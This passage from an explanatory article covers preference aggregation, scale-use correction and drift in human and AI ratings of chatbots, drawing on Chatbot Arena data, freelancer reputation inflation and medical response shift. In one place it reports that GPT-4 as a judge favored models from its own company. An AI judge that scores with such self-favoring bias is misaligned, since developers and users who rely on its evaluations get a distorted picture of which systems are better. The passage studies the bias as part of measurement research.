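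An example based on their proof shows how a better answer can go undetected in votes. Suppose one answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the other 80%. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. With β = 5, the minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because they hardly care. The total vote is almost exactly 50–50 for every pair, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If each user votes only once and the numbers are adjusted slightly, no method can tell which answer is special, however many users vote.

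In general, if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If users vote several times and the developer records who cast each vote, patterns in their votes might reveal the special answer. But the same limit applies to every method that never favors an answer that loses to all the others, and this includes the usual ones.

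Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most the square of that limit, or about 6.4 when β is 5, if training can move the model any distance from the original. If the model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't choose the two answers in each comparison independently. The exponential result relies on comparisons between answers very different from those the original model usually gives. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

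Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit a single reward, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It searches for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of every other allowed policy.

These are worst cases, not estimates of how much today's models lose. They also apply to Chatbot Arena, because it ranks whole models by the same Bradley–Terry formula. The top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

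### Measuring how people use the scale

Researchers can try to measure how raters differ, instead of choosing a rule. One method is the anchoring vignette, a short description that everyone rates. Suppose two people both rate their own health as 3 out of 5. One gives a fictional patient with back pain a 4, and the other gives the same patient a 2. The first person seems less healthy than the patient and the second healthier, so their equal ratings seem to reflect different levels of health. This conclusion assumes that both people imagine the patient as equally healthy, and that each judges the patient by the same standards they use for themselves.

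*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, which should have the same objective answer for everybody. Two such questions are enough to estimate how far a person shifts the scale and how much they stretch it. Suppose the answers to two calibration questions are 30 and 60 on a common scale from 0 to 100. P gives them scores of 1 and 5, and Q gives them 2 and 3. One of P's points then equals 7.5 points on the common scale, and one of Q's equals 30. Here are the scores from the opening example after this correction.

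| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater P | 60 | 30 |
| Rater Q | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 90 | 120 |

Y wins, as it did when we tripled Q's scores, but now there is a reason for the multiplier. The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the calibration questions as for everything else. It also assumes that P and Q consider the gap between the reference answers equally large. If the gap matters less to Q, the small difference in Q's scores is accurate, and the correction exaggerates Q's other opinions.

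In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how people use scales. These differences were related to demographics, so they may not cancel out when a researcher compares the averages of two groups. Some were specific to one aspect of well-being, which suggests that a correction based on how raters judge spelling may not work for their judgments of safety.

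For AI judges, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a many-facet Rasch model, which adds the judge's severity to the Rasch model for tests. The log-odds that a judge gives a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 are

θ − δ − α − τ<sub>*k*</sub>,

where θ is the ability of the AI system under test, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, α is the judge's severity, and τ<sub>*k*</sub> is the threshold for a score of *k*. The thresholds can be uneven, as in ordered probit, but every judge has the same ones. The model can therefore correct for a judge who is harsher than the others throughout the scale, but not for one who stays between 3 and 4. It wouldn't settle the dispute between P and Q, where the question is how much each person's points are worth.

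Separating a judge's severity from an assistant's ability also requires overlap in which assistants the judges score. If one judge scores only assistant A and another scores only assistant B, a low average for B could equally well be due to a weak assistant or a harsh judge.

Katoch and colleagues combined this model with a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and fitted both to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations. They estimated that GPT-4 favored models from its own company by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate, though they give no margin of error. Longer answers also had an advantage. The evidence that GPT-4 favored whichever answer came second is weaker than they suggest, because their interval for that effect includes zero. After the corrections, about one in ten pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

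They don't report estimates of severity, so these results don't show whether one number per judge is enough. The model also gives each AI system a single ability, which poorly describes a system that is good at tax questions and bad at questions about burns. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody has yet checked on a large scale whether corrected scores from AI judges measure the intended quality.

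## Do ratings keep their meaning over time?

The many-facet Rasch model gives each judge one severity, so it assumes that a judge who is strict in May will be equally strict in August. A developer who compares this year's average rating with last year's makes the same assumption. Having people rate the same items again later tests this assumption. If their scores change although the items haven't, the ratings have drifted.

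### Stricter votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, some old models stayed in use for months while better ones arrived, and visitors kept judging them without knowing which models they were. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that didn't change. These were either dated versions that companies offered as fixed or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. For each vote on a pair *p*, they modeled

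chance of "both are bad" = *a*<sub>*p*</sub> + *b* × (months since May 2023).

Each pair has its own constant *a*<sub>*p*</sub>, which accounts for how good the two models are, so *b* measures only how votes on the same pair changed. The estimate of *b* was 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

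The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the time, with no trend. Over those seven months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the margin of error allows a rise or fall of at most 1.9 points in the stronger model's win rate.

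The models on the site had improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Anyone who measured quality by that share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

### Harder prompts, altered models or different voters?

Voters may have become stricter, but they may instead have asked harder questions, or companies may have changed how they ran the models. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on parts of the data where the other two explanations should matter less.

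| Votes | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, difficulty and other features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Same voter, at least a month apart | 1.90 |
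| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The data include labels for prompt features such as language and difficulty but not the prompts themselves, so the evidence on prompts is indirect. Chen and colleagues calculated that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. That figure assumes that prompts can explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If they can explain 10%, the factor falls to 2.7.

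A company can give an unchanged model new instructions or a new length limit. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes, so the row for answers of stable length helps rule them out. The site's page also changed 56 times, but the share rose between changes too, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the analysis divides the period.

Individual voters became stricter over time, so the share didn't rise only because enthusiasts voted first and skeptics came later. Later newcomers were also stricter from the start, so experience on the site can't be the whole explanation. Voters weren't harsher just after seeing a strong model, which makes a short-term contrast effect unlikely. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better AI, though they had no data on which other AI systems the voters had used.

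The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a family or an office. The ranking was clearly stable only in 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. In the first months, the stronger model's share of wins fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below. The votes also can't show whether people raised their standard or looked more closely and noticed more mistakes.

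The button also records only whether an answer passes a threshold. If the quality voters see in the better answer of each pair is normally distributed, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% means that the threshold moved up by 0.29 standard deviations. The same move would raise a rejection rate of 50% by 11 points instead of 8. So we can't infer from this result how far an average on a five-point scale would have fallen, or whether the standards for a 2 and a 5 would have moved together.

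### Using unchanged models as a reference

Eighteen of the unchanged models had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that included them rose by 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18. A company that watched only its own model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

For each of these models, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted that drift from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

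This is good evidence that the drift affected all the models alike, and a developer can use the correction without knowing the cause. But the correction's success doesn't show that voters caused the drift. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the correction would have removed that effect too. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, a fixed set of prompts and answers that people judge again in each period.

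### When scores rise instead

Ratings of freelancers have drifted upward. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labor market where employers rate workers from 1 to 5 stars. The share of perfect ratings grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

Ratings may have risen because the workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the employers' written comments. They trained a model to predict the stars from early comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments became more positive, but this explained less than half of the rise in ratings. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

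The site had also begun asking employers for a private score, hidden from workers and other employers. The private scores fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least 4 stars in public. After ten months, the site started publishing averages of the private scores, and the scores immediately began to rise, although the tone of the comments barely changed.

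Workers usually couldn't tell who had given which private score, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain this rise. Filippas and colleagues favor the explanation that employers don't want to harm a worker's prospects. As low ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them. Voters on Chatbot Arena don't have this reason to be lenient, since they don't know whose model they are judging.

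Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether better labels could help on the same site. For 90 days, employers answered an extra question about each freelancer on a randomly assigned scale. On a plain scale from 0 to 5, 80.6% of the ratings were a 5. On scales with labels such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", the top label received at most 35.8% of ratings. The top label also meant more, since employers who gave it were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire the freelancer, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a 5.

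The labeled ratings showed no visible inflation over the 90 days, whereas the average on a new star scale the site launched in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in three months. Among employers who gave at least ten ratings, however, the labeled scores did rise gradually, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings.

The extra question was also private. Privacy can't explain why labels did better than numbers, since both were private, but labels might hold up less well over years of public use. The label "Best Freelancer I've Hired" also compares a freelancer with everyone else the employer has hired, so its meaning can change with every new hire. The same problem arises when someone rates AI answers against the best one they have seen.

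### Response shift

Health researchers call a change in what people mean by their ratings "response shift". The term comes from a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues examined a program to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the program than before it, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the program had changed the standard participants used to judge themselves.

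*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes three forms of response shift. In one, recalibration, people change how they use the scale. For example, a patient rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, then rates the same pain 3 after experiencing the extreme pain of renal colic. If the patient rates every pain as a share of the worst imaginable, every pain now scores 40% lower than before, and each point represents 1.67 times as much pain. Recalibration can therefore change the size of a point as well as the level of the scores.

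People's priorities can also change. After a car crash leaves someone permanently disabled, relationships may come to matter more to their quality of life than physical abilities. People's concept of what they are rating can change too, as when someone who has had depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

To detect recalibration, researchers often ask patients after treatment to rate again how they felt before it. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a man who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6, so his improvement shrinks from three points to one. But his memory may be wrong. Vanier and colleagues warn that people may work out how they used to feel from how much they expect to have changed. This problem is easier to avoid with AI systems, because a developer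 can save an old answer and show it to the rater again.

Response shift seems to be common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, 130 of which detected response shift. But the studies tested for 4,868 effects in total and detected response shift in only 16.3% of those tests. Typical recalibration effects were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the effects of changed priorities or concepts were usually smaller.

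### Error or a change in values?

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any change in scores that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. Whether drift is an error therefore depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. A change in the raters' standards is an error if a developer wants to know whether an assistant has improved. But if the goal is to measure user satisfaction, correcting for higher standards would hide the fact that the same assistant now satisfies fewer people. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both a measure with a fixed standard and a current one.

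Rankings can help distinguish a change in how a rater uses the scale from a change in the rater's priorities. Suppose a rater scores accuracy and warmth from 1 to 5 and averages the two scores.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Equal weights | 80% accuracy, 20% warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Answer Y | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

If the rater only becomes stricter, both totals fall but X stays ahead, whereas Y overtakes X if the rater comes to care more about accuracy. So when people consistently rank the same saved answers in a new order, something other than their use of the numbers has changed. On Chatbot Arena, the stronger model's share of wins stayed steady in 2024, which suggests there was no large change of this kind, although an average over many pairs could hide changes in opposite directions.

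A reward model trained on old comparisons will keep scoring X above Y after people have come to prefer Y. Whether to retrain it depends on whose values should count, those of the people who made the comparisons or those of the assistant's current users.

### Examiners over a day and over years

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, studied a practical exam for medical students. The examiners scored live students and, in between, videos of other students. Some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter.

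But when Yeates and colleagues analyzed the live students and the videos together, they found no such trend. Of three earlier studies, one found examiners became more lenient during the exam, one found they became slightly stricter, and one found no general change. A developer therefore can't correct for drift within a session by assuming its direction. Mixing the answers from different assistants in random order is safer, because drift then affects all the assistants about equally.

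Accuracy can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. They correctly called 82.7% of healthy cases healthy in the early morning, but only 71.7% in the late morning. They may have been tired or become quicker to suspect cancer. To tell which, we would also need to know whether they found more of the real cancers.

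Testing organizations check for drift between years by rescoring some old responses along with the new ones. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, call this trend scoring. Statistical models can also let each rater's severity vary over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, assumes that a rater's severity in one period is related to their severity in the period before.

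Drift can be small enough to ignore. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that the total effect of drift in one large testing program was less than one point on tests whose scores span 432 to 582 points. The company is a test-scoring business, so it has an interest in this result.

### Replacing the AI judge

Developers regularly replace AI judges with newer models. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of model affects ratings by having nine models rate the same 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupation. The models estimated how far AI could speed up each task, rather than judging an assistant's behavior. The researchers then combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each British worker's job.

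The average score was 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With OpenAI's models it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The order of the jobs was much more stable, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between models.

Choosing a replacement judge from the same company does little to keep the order of tasks consistent. Agreement was 0.745 between different versions of Gemini and 0.756 between models from different companies, where 1 means that two models put the tasks in exactly the same order. Repeated runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.962 on the same measure. A developer who tests a judge by running it several times will therefore greatly underestimate the effect of replacing it.

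Some of the changes may reflect new information. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave relatively higher ratings than Gemini 1.5 Pro to tasks that people often use AI assistants for. Henseke and colleagues can't tell whether the newer model's training data described how people use AI or whether the model was better at interpreting the tasks.

Newer judges aren't consistently stricter either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity changed in all five of the essay-scoring model updates it examined, but the direction and size of the change varied even among models from the same company. A standard measure of agreement between scorers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next. A judge can also change when the model stays the same. *Who Drifted*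 (2026) simulated an unannounced policy change by telling a judge to pick the lower score whenever it was undecided between two.

Trend scoring also works for AI judges, and it is cheaper than with people. Suppose last year's assistant averaged 3.8 with the old judge, and this year's averages 4.1 with a new one. The developer has the new judge score last year's transcripts too. If they now average 4.0, the change of judge accounts for 0.2 points of the rise and the change in the assistant for 0.1.

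That calculation assumes the new judge is more lenient by the same amount at every level of quality. If it is more lenient only with weak answers, a better assistant will benefit less from the change, so the saved transcripts should cover the whole range of quality. No correction can restore distinctions that the new judge doesn't make. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals one and the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

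### Comparisons need a reference too

Scores from comparisons have a different problem, because they depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose a model's Bradley–Terry score is 1 point above the average of its opponents, so it beats an average opponent about 73% of the time. If better models raise the average by 2 points, the same model beats an average opponent only about 27% of the time. On a site that resets the average score to zero every month, the model's score will fall from 1 to −1.

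The Bradley–Terry model determines only the gaps between scores, so someone has to choose a fixed point. Chen and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a rating of 1000. On that scale, the average rating of the models in use rose from 823 to 1067 over the period, showing progress that the "both are bad" votes did not show.

Old and new models may never be compared directly. Their scores are then connected only through a chain of comparisons with other models, and comparing them relies on the Bradley–Terry formula at every link. According to Chen and colleagues, Singh and others argued in 2025 that old comparisons stop representing current performance as prompts change and sites retire models. A site can reduce the number of links by keeping several old models in use.

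A single reference model fixes the scale's zero but not its unit, so the gaps between models' ratings still shrink if voters become less consistent. A site can check for this by keeping at least two unchanged models and tracking whether the gap between their ratings changes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the unit was stable in 2024 but not in 2023.

Drift in absolute judgments can also affect comparisons through the way a site counts votes. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56% as voters become stricter. Its overall score then falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale falls from 0.48 to 0.38. Over the whole period, ratings based on decisive votes alone correlated at 0.999 with the ratings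 that included half wins, so counting half wins hardly affects the order of the models. But it can make a gap measured in 2024 look smaller than the same gap measured in 2023.
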